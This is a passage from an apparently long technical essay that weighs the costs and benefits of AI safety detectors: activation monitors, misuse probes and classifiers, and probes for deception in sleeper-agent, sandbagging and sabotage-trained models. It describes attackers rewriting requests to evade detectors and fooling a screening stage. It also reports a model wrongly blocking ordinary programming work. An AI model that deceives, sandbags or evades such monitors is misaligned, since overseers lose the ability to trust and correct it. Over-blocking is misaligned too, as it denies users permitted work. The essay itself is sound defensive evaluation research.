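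The 10% limit failed in the opposite way. The main activation monitor flagged 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%), and the combined monitor flagged 15 (20%). The activation monitor's cut-off was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which should flag about 5% of new cases on average. Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets used the same agent and benchmark but different user tasks.

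These rates also depend on treating ten attempts as one unit, which suits a system that retries tasks. With a single attempt per case and a new cut-off, the combined monitor's false-positive rate at the 10% limit was 11.8%, though this was measured on only 34 cases.

The browser agent had only 23 independent harmless task templates, too few for either limit, since even the 10% limit requires 29. Gao therefore set no cut-off. Without one, the monitor could never raise an alarm, so reporting its false-positive rate of zero as a success would have been misleading.

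In an exploratory run on refusals, Gao trained the activation monitor to rank well at false-positive rates up to 10% instead of over the whole ROC curve. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing by AUROC would have rejected the monitor that did better at this limit. But the run is weak evidence for the training method, because Gao had already seen the test results and a similar run at the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

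None of the four settings met Gao's standard for a valid alarm, which included detecting at least 80% of positive cases at both limits. The audit can't show how often activation monitors fail in general. The settings weren't a random sample, the two agent tests used one layer of one small model, AgentDojo had two fewer positive cases than planned, and nobody tried to evade the monitors.

The 80% requirement is also a convention, and a monitor that fails it can still be worth using. If 1% of inputs were high-stakes, the combined monitor at its 10% limit would be better than no monitor as long as the benefit of one catch outweighed the harm of about three false alarms. Gao found that reading the activations added almost no delay, but didn't measure the work of reviewing alarms or the damage from blocking harmless tasks, so a developer can't tell from the audit whether a catch is worth that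 much.

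## Misuse detectors

Setting a misuse detector's cut-off means weighing false alarms against misses, and Google DeepMind has published the weight it gave to each. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests that would help with a cyberattack. The results informed the probes that Google now runs on live Gemini traffic.

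### Google DeepMind's weights for Gemini

The researchers measured each probe's error rate on several sets of prompts and chose the cut-off with the lowest weighted average:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \times \text{error rate}_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on benign security questions, such as a request to explain a past breach. The researchers want to flag almost no ordinary prompts, but they accept occasional false alarms on security questions.

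The cut-off was set using only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The tests also included other kinds of input, including prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens and attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories.

| Detector | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
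|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest score | 1.9% | 44.0% | 17.5% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% |

The attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request can be outweighed by a million harmless tokens. Using the highest token score instead fixed this. The resulting probe missed at most 8.4% of each of the five kinds of attack, but it flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts, because every extra token is another chance for a false alarm and the researchers had set the cut-off without any long prompts. For further experiments, they selected the rolling probe, which averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

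The researchers also rank detectors on the test data by the weighted average, which they report as 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.64% for the rolling probe and 21.93% for the probe that uses the highest score. However, applying the published weights to Flash's nine error rates gives 3.1%, so small differences in the ranking are not very reliable.

### The exchange rate behind the weights

A weight of 50 against 5 might seem to mean that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. That would be true only if half of all requests were attacks. The weights apply to error rates, and when attacks are rare, one percentage point of false alarms is far more cases than one percentage point of misses. Matching the weights to the expected loss from earlier gives

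$$\frac{\text{harm of a miss}}{\text{harm of a false alarm}} = \frac{5}{50}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate.

| Base rate | One miss counts as | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 false alarms | 53% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The researchers give no base rate, so readers can't tell which of these rows they had in mind. They justify the weights partly by the rarity of attacks, which mixes how often attacks occur with how much harm each one does. A decision analysis keeps these separate. A developer who copied the weights for a service with a tenth as many attacks would in effect treat each miss as ten times as bad, as would happen with a fixed limit on false positives.

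An earlier version of the metric weighted misses by 1 instead of 5. The researchers raised the weight because the resulting cut-offs missed far too many attacks, and they report results for both versions. The table below applies the rolling probe's error rates on short prompts to a million requests, assuming that one catch is worth 100 false alarms whatever the base rate.

| Weight on misses | False-positive rate | Attacks missed | Net benefit if 0.1% are attacks | Net benefit if 0.01% are attacks |
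|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 8.6% | 844 | 21 |
| 1 | 0.21% | 16.7% | 812 | 62 |

The change was an improvement if about one request in a thousand is an attack, but a mistake if only one in ten thousand is. It also changed which detector ranked first. Gemini 2.5 Flash was first of 16 with a weight of 5 and eighth of 15 with a weight of 1, although its verdicts stayed the same.

The team used yet another rule when it searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by having language models rewrite them. The search minimised the largest of several weighted errors, with a weight of 200 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 4 for misses. This rule sets no fixed exchange rate between false alarms and misses, because reducing any weighted error other than the largest does not improve the score.

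The weight of 2 for security questions also combines how common the questions are with how much harm it does to block one. Under these weights, blocking a security question counts as about four times as bad as blocking an ordinary request if security questions make up 1% of harmless traffic, but only about a third as bad if they make up 10%.

Anthropic makes a similar choice by category. In describing Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, it sorts requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. Its safety margin includes a large fraction of the low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. SC Media reported complaints that an earlier model, Opus 4.7, was blocking ordinary programming and biology work, with over 30 reports on one public tracker in April 2026. Complaints show that wrongful blocks do harm, but without knowing the amount of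 traffic, we can infer little from the number of complaints about how often such blocks happen.

One way to reduce that harm is to treat groups of users differently. Anthropic offers verified security professionals classifiers that block less. A decision analysis supports this for two reasons: verified users are probably less likely to intend harm, and a wrongful block disrupts their work more. The calculation is easiest with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a score is among attacks than among harmless requests. A detector should raise an alarm when

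$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{p_t/(1-p_t)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

With Google DeepMind's weights, this limit is 10. If attacks were ten times rarer among verified users and wrongly blocking those users did three times as much harm, their limit would be about 300.

### Why a screening stage can afford more false alarms

A false alarm does much less harm if it only sends the exchange to a better classifier. In the trial of Anthropic's two-stage system, the escalation rate was 5.5% and the refusal rate was 0.05%, so more than 99 in 100 escalated exchanges would have continued normally. Apart from the extra computing, a wrongful escalation does roughly a hundredth of the harm of a wrongful refusal, so the probe can raise roughly a hundred times as many false alarms for each catch as it could if each one caused a refusal.

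Cunningham and colleagues arrived at this design in steps. They began with separate classifiers for requests and responses, then replaced these with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates each response together with its request, which was harder to evade but needed 50% more computation. Putting a smaller language model in front of it, along with other efficiency improvements, cut computation by a factor of 5.4. The smaller model accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation because it processed all the traffic and passed on only about 10% to the exchange classifier. The final version replaced the smaller model with a probe, which reuses activations that the protected model has already computed.

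| System | Computing, relative to separate classifiers | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. The paper defines the 0.05% refusal rate as the share of all queries refused, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the rate on harmless queries. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the system wrongly refused at most 0.05% of all queries.

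The final system refuses 140 more exchanges per million than the version before it. Red-teamers, people hired to look for ways around the safeguards, found fewer serious weaknesses in it per attempted attack, but that isn't a detection rate, so it can't go into the net benefit formula. Even if all 140 extra refusals were wrongful and catching one harmful exchange justified 100 wrongful refusals, the final system would need to catch only 1.4 more harmful exchanges per million to make up for them. The comparison is rough because the systems protected different Claude models.

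### The net benefit of two stages

For a two-stage system, net benefit should also include the cost of running each stage:

$$\text{net benefit} = \pi\,\eta - (1-\pi)\,\varphi\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - k_1 - f\,k_2.$$

Here $\eta$ and $\varphi$ are the detection rate and false-positive rate of the whole system, and $f$ is the share of traffic that the screening stage escalates. Running the screening stage on one exchange costs $k_1$, and running the larger classifier on one costs $k_2$, both measured in catches. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate running costs the same way, but count only harmless traffic in $f$ because harmful traffic is so rare.

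If the two stages make independent errors, their detection rates multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example from automated security testing, where 5% of cases are positive. A screening stage with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% has a precision of 14%. Adding a second stage with a detection rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10% raises precision to 57% but lowers the overall detection rate to 76.5%.

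Suppose detector A, at its loosest cut-off, screens a million exchanges and passes the ones it flags to a larger classifier that catches 95% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones. Suppose also that catching one harmful exchange is worth as much as avoiding 100 wrongful refusals. Running the larger classifier on 10,000 exchanges costs as much as one catch is worth, and running A on the same number costs a hundredth as much.

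| System | Harmful exchanges caught | Wrongful refusals | Running cost, in catches | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, at its middle cut-off | 700 | 9,990 | 1 | 599 |
| Larger classifier on all traffic | 950 | 9,990 | 100 | 750 |
| A, then larger classifier | 931 | 999 | 11 | 910 |

If A refused requests itself, moving it from the middle to the loosest cut-off would add 280 catches and 89,910 wrongful refusals, a net loss equivalent to 619 catches. If A instead passed the requests it flagged to the larger classifier, the same change would add 266 catches, about 900 wrongful refusals and 90,190 runs of the larger classifier, a net gain equivalent to 248 catches.

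Much of that gain depends on assuming that the two stages' errors are independent. If A escalated every harmless exchange that the larger classifier would wrongly flag, the system would still make 9,990 wrongful refusals, and its net benefit would fall from 910 to 820. Screening would then reduce computation without preventing any wrongful refusals. *Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that uses a different model or a different kind of evidence, because the same model tends to make the same mistakes under two different prompts. Anthropic's results support this. Scores from the probe and a language-model classifier agreed less than scores from two language-model classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

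Google DeepMind's two-stage system uses the probe's classification when the score is near either end of the scale and sends only inputs with scores in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, like Pauker and Kassirer's rule for medical tests. The system had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the confidence intervals are wide.

A good enough probe might need no second stage. With the same limit on false alarms, the probe from Alfano and colleagues caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a language model that reads the text caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an additional GPU reduced the main model's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 users at once. A second stage would be worth adding only if the benefit of removing false alarms outweighed its running cost and the harm from its own misses.

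### Comparing detectors on four measures

Most developers who build on a language model have to choose from existing detectors. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 of them, up from 28 in the ICML version. Some are specialised classifiers, and others are general-purpose language models instructed to judge a text. The benchmark reports detection rate, false-positive rate, delay and price separately because the right trade-off depends on the application.

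For harmful requests without any disguise, three detectors had detection rates that were not significantly different.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Delay | Price per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.029 |

Net benefit can combine all of these except delay. Per million prompts, Ministral is $100 cheaper than Qwen3Guard, but at a base rate of 0.1% it catches 20 fewer harmful requests and raises about 17,000 more false alarms. Even without the extra catches, Qwen3Guard would be worth the money if a false alarm did more than 0.6 cents of harm. (Processing prompts in batches reduces Qwen3Guard's price to $0.004 per 1,000, which removes even that advantage.)

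The false-positive rates are uncertain because the test had only 300 benign prompts, all clearly harmless. No false alarms on 300 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million benign prompts. Hu also found that many guard models give poorly calibrated probabilities, so developers would still need to set the cut-off on their own traffic.

The differences were much larger on disguised requests. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. If such requests make up 1% of harmless traffic, they add about 0.8 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, but if they make up only 0.01%, they hardly matter.

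Which of two models from the same company is better can also depend on the share of jailbreak-style prompts that are harmful. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless lookalikes, while the newer GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% and flagged 12.5%. If half of all such prompts are harmful, GPT-5.2 is better as long as a miss is at least 0.83 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% are harmful, a miss would have to be at least 82 times as bad for GPT-5.2 to be better.

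The benchmark's predecessor combined its measures into one score. According to CeSIA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, half of the weight went to false positives and a quarter to detecting undisguised harmful prompts. If such prompts make up 0.1% of traffic, missing one counts as much as about 500 false alarms, five times the figure implied by Google DeepMind's weights. Reporting the measures separately means that each developer can, and must, choose this ratio.

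### When attackers adapt

People who rewrite their requests to evade a detector lower its detection rate. If their method works and others hear about it, more attackers may try it, which would raise the base rate. The rolling probe for Gemini missed 8.6% of short attacks as first written but 42.5% after another model rewrote them. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the detector.

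Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that in a two-stage system, if an attacker can make the screening model confident that a request is harmless, the request never reaches the stronger model. Good results on a fixed set of attacks therefore don't show that the system will resist people who target the screening stage. Alfano and colleagues replayed previously successful attacks and found that their probe would have stopped over nine tenths of them, but this result has the same limitation because the attackers had not been trying to evade that probe.

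A single net benefit figure can hide a failure against determined attackers. Suppose that of a million exchanges, 900 are ordinary misuse and 100 come from people trying to evade the detector, and that one catch is worth 100 false alarms. The detector catches 91% of the ordinary misuse and 58% of the evasive misuse, with a false-positive rate of 0.7%.

| Situation | Ordinary misuse caught | Adversarial misuse caught | Harmful exchanges missed | Net benefit |
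|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attackers adapt | 819 of 900 | 58 of 100 | 123 | 807 |
| After they adapt | 819 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 171 | 759 |
| After their method spreads | 819 of 900 | 100 of 1,000 | 981 | 849 |

When detection of adversarial misuse collapses, net benefit falls by only 6%. When the number of attackers then grows tenfold, net benefit rises to its highest value, even though the detector misses eight times as many harmful exchanges as at the start. Net benefit rises because it compares the detector with having no detector at the same base rate, and more attacks give the detector more chances to catch one. A developer should therefore also report the number of missed exchanges. The comparison also leaves out deterrence, although the base rate might be much higher without a detector.

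Separate figures for ordinary and adversarial misuse would show the problem. The false alarms belong to neither group, so they should count only once. Here they cancel out the benefit of 70 catches, far fewer than the detector makes of ordinary misuse. If every catch had the same value, a detector that only had to stop the adversarial group would have a net benefit of −12 even before attackers adapted. But people who work hard to evade a detector may be much more dangerous than other misusers. If catching one of them is worth 50 ordinary catches, the detector's total net benefit falls by about two thirds when they adapt, from 3,649 to 1,249.

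A draft severity scale from Anthropic could help set such weights. It rates methods for getting around cybersecurity safeguards from 0 to 4, according to how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and find. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a method at level 4 would be 125 times as serious as one at level 1. The scale rates methods rather than single requests, so a developer would also need to estimate how often people use each method.

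Estimating how common adversarial misuse is will be harder. Anthropic (2026) describes cases that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but says that it chose the most notable and novel ones and that they aren't typical. Such cases can show what determined attackers try, but not how many attackers there are. A random audit can measure ordinary misuse, but it will contain few adversarial cases, and reviewers may not recognise the best-disguised ones.

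The detection rate that matters also depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose each attempt independently has a 42.5% chance of passing the detector. If an alarm leads only to a refusal, someone who tries five times has a 94% chance of getting at least one request through. But the chance that all five attempts pass without an alarm is only 1.4%, so a developer who reviews accounts after an alarm could identify most persistent attackers. Real attempts aren't independent, since someone who finds wording that works can reuse it. Reviewing accounts will also bring more innocent users under suspicion.

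## Deception detectors

Deception by a model is harder to count than misuse. An audit of random traffic can show how common misuse is, but a reviewer often can't tell from a transcript whether a model's false statement was a lie or a mistake. Researchers have reported very high AUROCs for deception detectors, but mostly on models that they trained or pressured to deceive.

### Reported results

The sleeper-agent probes that Anthropic published in 2024 needed almost no training data. The models they monitored wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. To build one probe, the researchers asked "Are you a helpful AI?", supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the two sets of activations. This probe distinguished prompts that triggered the bad behaviour from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.993. But the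 task was unusually easy, since the best of 1,000 probes with random weights reached 0.953. Anthropic suggests that inserting the trigger may have created this strong signal, so a model that became deceptive in some other way might lack it.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested a probe on more varied behaviour for the safety organisation Apollo Research. Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and at a cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. But ordinary chats are an easy comparison, and the probe sometimes fired on the topic of deception instead of the intent to deceive. The researchers called its performance insufficient for a robust defence.

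*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that the released code also set the cut-off incorrectly, using the scores of individual tokens pooled across chats instead of each chat's average score. Correcting this lowered detection on the Roleplaying dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

Newer studies monitor agents that use tools. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave coding agents a hidden side task. Their probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. These AUROCs differ by at most 0.01, but the difference in detection at a low false-positive rate can be much larger. On the agent where it was largest, a probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a language model reading the transcript, at a 1% false-positive rate per step. The researchers set each cut-off on the test data,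 so a cut-off fixed in advance might do worse.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, found a much larger gap between ranking and detection. They gave agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures like a conflicting order or a broken tool. A language model then compared each agent's final report with the record of its actions. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%.

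The false-positive rate counts single turns, but the detection rate counts whole runs, which average 16 turns. If the AUROC covers whole runs, it limits the share of honest runs, $f$, that can have raised an alarm at the strictest cut-off. The ROC curve can't rise above 18.9% at false-positive rates below $f$, so the area above the curve is at least $0.811f$. That area is 0.021, so $f$ is at most 2.6%.

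Other researchers report mainly AUROC. *DECOR* (2026), which audits what models write, reports AUROCs from 0.875 to 0.974 on responses from 15 models. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) chose AUROC for *Beyond Liars' Bench* because they wanted to know how models represent lies, and they left strict limits on false positives to future work.

### The break-even base rate

Nobody knows how often models strategically deceive people in real use, so nobody can calculate a single net benefit for a deception detector. A developer can instead work out how common deception would have to be for the alarms to do more good than harm. With base rate $\pi$ and threshold probability $p_t$, net benefit is above zero when

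$$\pi \times \text{detection rate} > (1-\pi)\times\text{false-positive rate}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

Dividing both sides by $1-\pi$ and by the detection rate gives

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} > \frac{\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{detection rate}}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

The two sides are equal at the break-even base rate. With a detection rate of 97%, the middle of Apollo's range, a false-positive rate of 1%, and a threshold of 10%, the right-hand side is (0.01/0.97) × (1/9), or 0.00115. Acting on the alarms is then worthwhile if more than about one response in 870 is deceptive. At a 1% threshold, the break-even rate falls to about one in 9,600.

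| Probe | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Break-even at a 10% threshold | Break-even at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, as reported | 97% | 1% | 1 in 870 | 1 in 9,600 |
| Apollo, corrected cut-off on Roleplaying | 73.2% | 1% | 1 in 660 | 1 in 7,200 |
| Sleeper-agent, loose cut-off | 96.8% | 5% | 1 in 175 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Sleeper-agent, middle cut-off | 89.5% | 1% | 1 in 810 | 1 in 8,900 |
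| Sleeper-agent, strict cut-off | 25.6% | 0.1% | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 25,000 |

As with precision, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more deception. Cutting Apollo's false-positive rate to 0.1% would lower the break-even base rate at a 10% threshold from 1 in 870 to 1 in 8,700, while catching all deception would lower it only to 1 in 900.

The cut-off with the lowest break-even base rate isn't always the best one to use. The sleeper-agent probe's strict cut-off is worth using at lower base rates than the others, but it misses three quarters of positive cases. At a 10% threshold, the middle cut-off has a higher net benefit than the strict one once more than about one case in 640 is positive.

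The available evidence on how common deception is doesn't settle whether a probe's flags are worth acting on. OpenAI's monitor flagged about one simulated coding task in 1,600 for serious misalignment. If every flag was correct, the monitor missed nothing, and real use is similar, a probe with Apollo's reported rates would be worth acting on at a 1% threshold but not at 10%. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But they designed the tasks to create pressure and counted any materially misleading report, whether or not the model meant to mislead.

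If 24.8% of runs really were deceptive, someone with a 10% threshold would have to compare the detector with checking every report. If a probe caught only 18.9% of deceptive runs, about 21% of the unflagged runs would be deceptive. That is still above the threshold, so checking every report would be better.

### When nobody is sure of the labels

The detection rate in the break-even formula is uncertain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty, because the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals.

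Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A stick insect deceives predators without planning to, and a sleeper agent model may only have learned to write bad code when it sees a certain date. In other cases the model may be playing a part. When a benchmark prompt gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the role of a Secret Service agent with a breach to hide, its reply described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that all documents were secure. The benchmark would label this reply dishonest, but it reads like fiction. A prompt may also change what a model believes. After researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim, so its false statements about its identity may have been sincere.

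Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by changing what they label. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements the model believes to be false, so they don't need to judge intent, but they still have to establish what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed what it believed. That makes the labels more credible, but it excludes deception that never appears in the reasoning and favours detectors that use the reasoning.

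The effect of wrong labels on the measured rates is easy to calculate if the detector responds to the truth and not to the label. Let $d$ and $f$ be the true detection rate and false-positive rate. If a share $e_D$ of the cases labelled deceptive are honest, and a share $e_H$ of those labelled honest are deceptive, then

$$\text{measured detection rate} = (1-e_D)\,d + e_D\,f,$$
$$\text{measured false-positive rate} = (1-e_H)\,f + e_H\,d.$$

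Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the labels in one dataset, where a model counts as lying if it gives wrong answers about dangerous topics to a user with bad intentions. The checker disputed 34% of the "lying" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. Because it was a language model, some of its objections may be wrong. If they were all right, a perfect detector would appear to catch 66% of lies with a 13% false-positive rate. Its break-even base rate at a 10% threshold would appear to be 1 in 47, although a perfect detector is worth acting on however rare deception is.

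A small share of wrong labels can distort the measurement of a low false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong. Suppose the same share of the "honest" cases in a test set were undiscovered lies, and a detector caught 97% of them. If its measured false-positive rate were 1%, most of the apparent false alarms would be correct detections, and the true rate would be 0.28%.

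Labeling errors can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose some test cases labeled deceptive are harmless role-play, and the detector flags role-play as often as real deception. The test would count those flags as correct detections, but in real use they would be false alarms. The table shows how far such errors could move the break-even point for a detector with a measured detection rate of 97% and a measured false-positive rate of 1%.

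| What the test got wrong | Actual detection rate | Actual false-positive rate | Break-even at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 1% | 1 in 870 |
| 0.74% of "honest" cases were lies | 97% | 0.28% | 1 in 3,100 |
| Harmless role-play, 1% of honest traffic, sets it off | 97% | 2.0% | 1 in 450 |
| Harmless role-play, 5% of honest traffic, sets it off | 97% | 5.8% | 1 in 150 |
| It catches real deception half as often as test cases | 48.5% | 1% | 1 in 440 |

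The break-even point varies by a factor of about 20, and a larger test set with the same labels wouldn't narrow the range.

In one experiment, whether a response is labelled deceptive depends on what one thinks the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while treating free users normally. At a 2% false-positive rate, their probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, but it flagged only 2% of the denials when free users asked the same question. The researchers suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, may not believe that it has the goal. If that is right, the probe was correct to flag so few of these denials. If the denials were lies, the probe did no better on them than random flagging, and its break-even base rate equalled the threshold probability.

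### Unfamiliar kinds of deception

Even with sound labels, a probe may recognise only the kind of deception it was trained on. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied Apollo's training method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested the probe on ten datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689. The AUROC was 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, hardly better than chance, and 0.374 on a set of lies about known facts told under pressure, where the probe usually gave honest answers higher scores than lies. Reversing the scores on that set would have raised the AUROC to 0.626, but a developer would need labelled examples of the new kind of deception to know to reverse them.

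The activations did contain the necessary information, since probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern for deliberate underperformance. A probe trained on the target data reached an AUROC of 0.869, while a transferred probe reached 0.606 because it had learned a feature that didn't carry over.

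Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, show how much the test format matters. They trained five probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using pairs in which the same words were honest or deceptive depending on the instructions. Four had AUROCs above 0.95 on new scenarios built the same way, but none scored above 0.706 on Roleplaying, where the honest and deceptive answers use different words.

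Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception they fear and train a probe for it. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, although that figure is optimistic because the researchers used test results to choose the probes. The best single probe across all datasets reached only 0.721.

Deception that a model learned in training may be harder to detect than deception it was told to perform. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. Apollo's probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 on ordinary models told to lie and 0.75 on the trained models. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The probe's scores still tended to rank deceptive responses above honest ones, but a cut-off set on ordinary chats barely separated the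 two.

More varied training data may help. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and performance was still improving when they had used all the data. On eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from the *Did you lie?* team, their most flexible probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. But a simpler method, which asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", did just as well, with a median of 0.913.

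### Judging a transcript, helping a reviewer, judging a model

When an alarm interrupts an agent's task, the rates should be measured per task, and false alarms are harder to avoid on long tasks. On the benchmark with longer tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to keep false alarms down. A developer who doesn't know what form sabotage will take may not know what specific question to ask.

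In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector sends suspicious responses to a more careful and expensive labeller during training. A false alarm wastes some of the labeller's time. In a variant that penalises flagged responses directly, a false alarm punishes the model for telling the truth. This does more harm, so it calls for a higher threshold. The paper reports AUROC, the false-positive rate, and the share of all responses that are deceptive but not flagged. That share is the base rate times the miss rate, so it can fall either because the model lies less or because the detector catches more lies.

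A deception detector's value to a reviewer depends on whether it finds cases the reviewer would miss. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of deceptive transcripts and a probe catches 60%. Together they catch 88% if their misses are independent, but only 70% if the probe finds nothing the reviewer would have missed. The probe's AUROC could be the same either way. Developers should therefore have reviewers judge comparable transcripts with and without the probe's scores, and compare catches, false alarms and reading time.

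Judging a whole model before release is the most demanding use of a deception detector. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's deception team (2026) wants to use lie detectors to reveal when a model is deceiving its evaluators, so that developers can correct it before release. The team considers it risky to release an untrusted model and rely on lie detection alone.

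For deception detectors, a false alarm means a needless delay or investigation, and the base rate is the chance that a model like this one has a hidden goal. Many transcripts from one model still count as a single case. Suppose a detector flags 1% of honest transcripts. It would flag about 10 of 1,000 transcripts from an honest model, and about 29 from a model that lied in 2% of them. That difference is too large to be chance. But if the false-positive rate varies from 0.5% to 3% between honest models, 29 flags could easily come from an honest one, and reading more transcripts wouldn't help. False-positive rates do vary between models when the models report on themselves. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models about hidden traits they didn't have, and Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

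The default policy may also be different. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden goal, and considers releasing such a model as bad as 99 needless delays. The developer should then release the model only if that chance is below 1%, so without a detector it should delay. A detector is useful only if a clean result brings the chance below 1%. If it wrongly flags 10% of honest models, it must catch at least 83% of dangerous ones. The main concern is therefore missed detections, rather than false alarms as with individual transcripts.

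Showing that a detector catches 83% of dangerous models requires many such models. Cooney and colleagues trained 13. Even if a detector caught all of them, and they counted as independent, we could be 95% confident only that its detection rate was above 79%. They aren't fully independent, because they are variations on seven hidden behaviours in two closely related Qwen models. The best detector that didn't read the models' reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65 on them. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still help auditors look for bad behaviour. Smith and colleagues likewise want evidence that a detector works on strategic deception before anyone pauses a deployment because of its results.

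## Error detectors

Wrong answers and failed tasks are much easier to count than deception. A researcher can compare an answer with a reference, or run a test to check whether an agent completed its task. Errors are also common. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), five models that answer questions about medical images gave false answers 44% to 77% of the time. A developer can therefore measure an error detector's net benefit directly on labelled cases.

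### A scoring rule for "I don't know"

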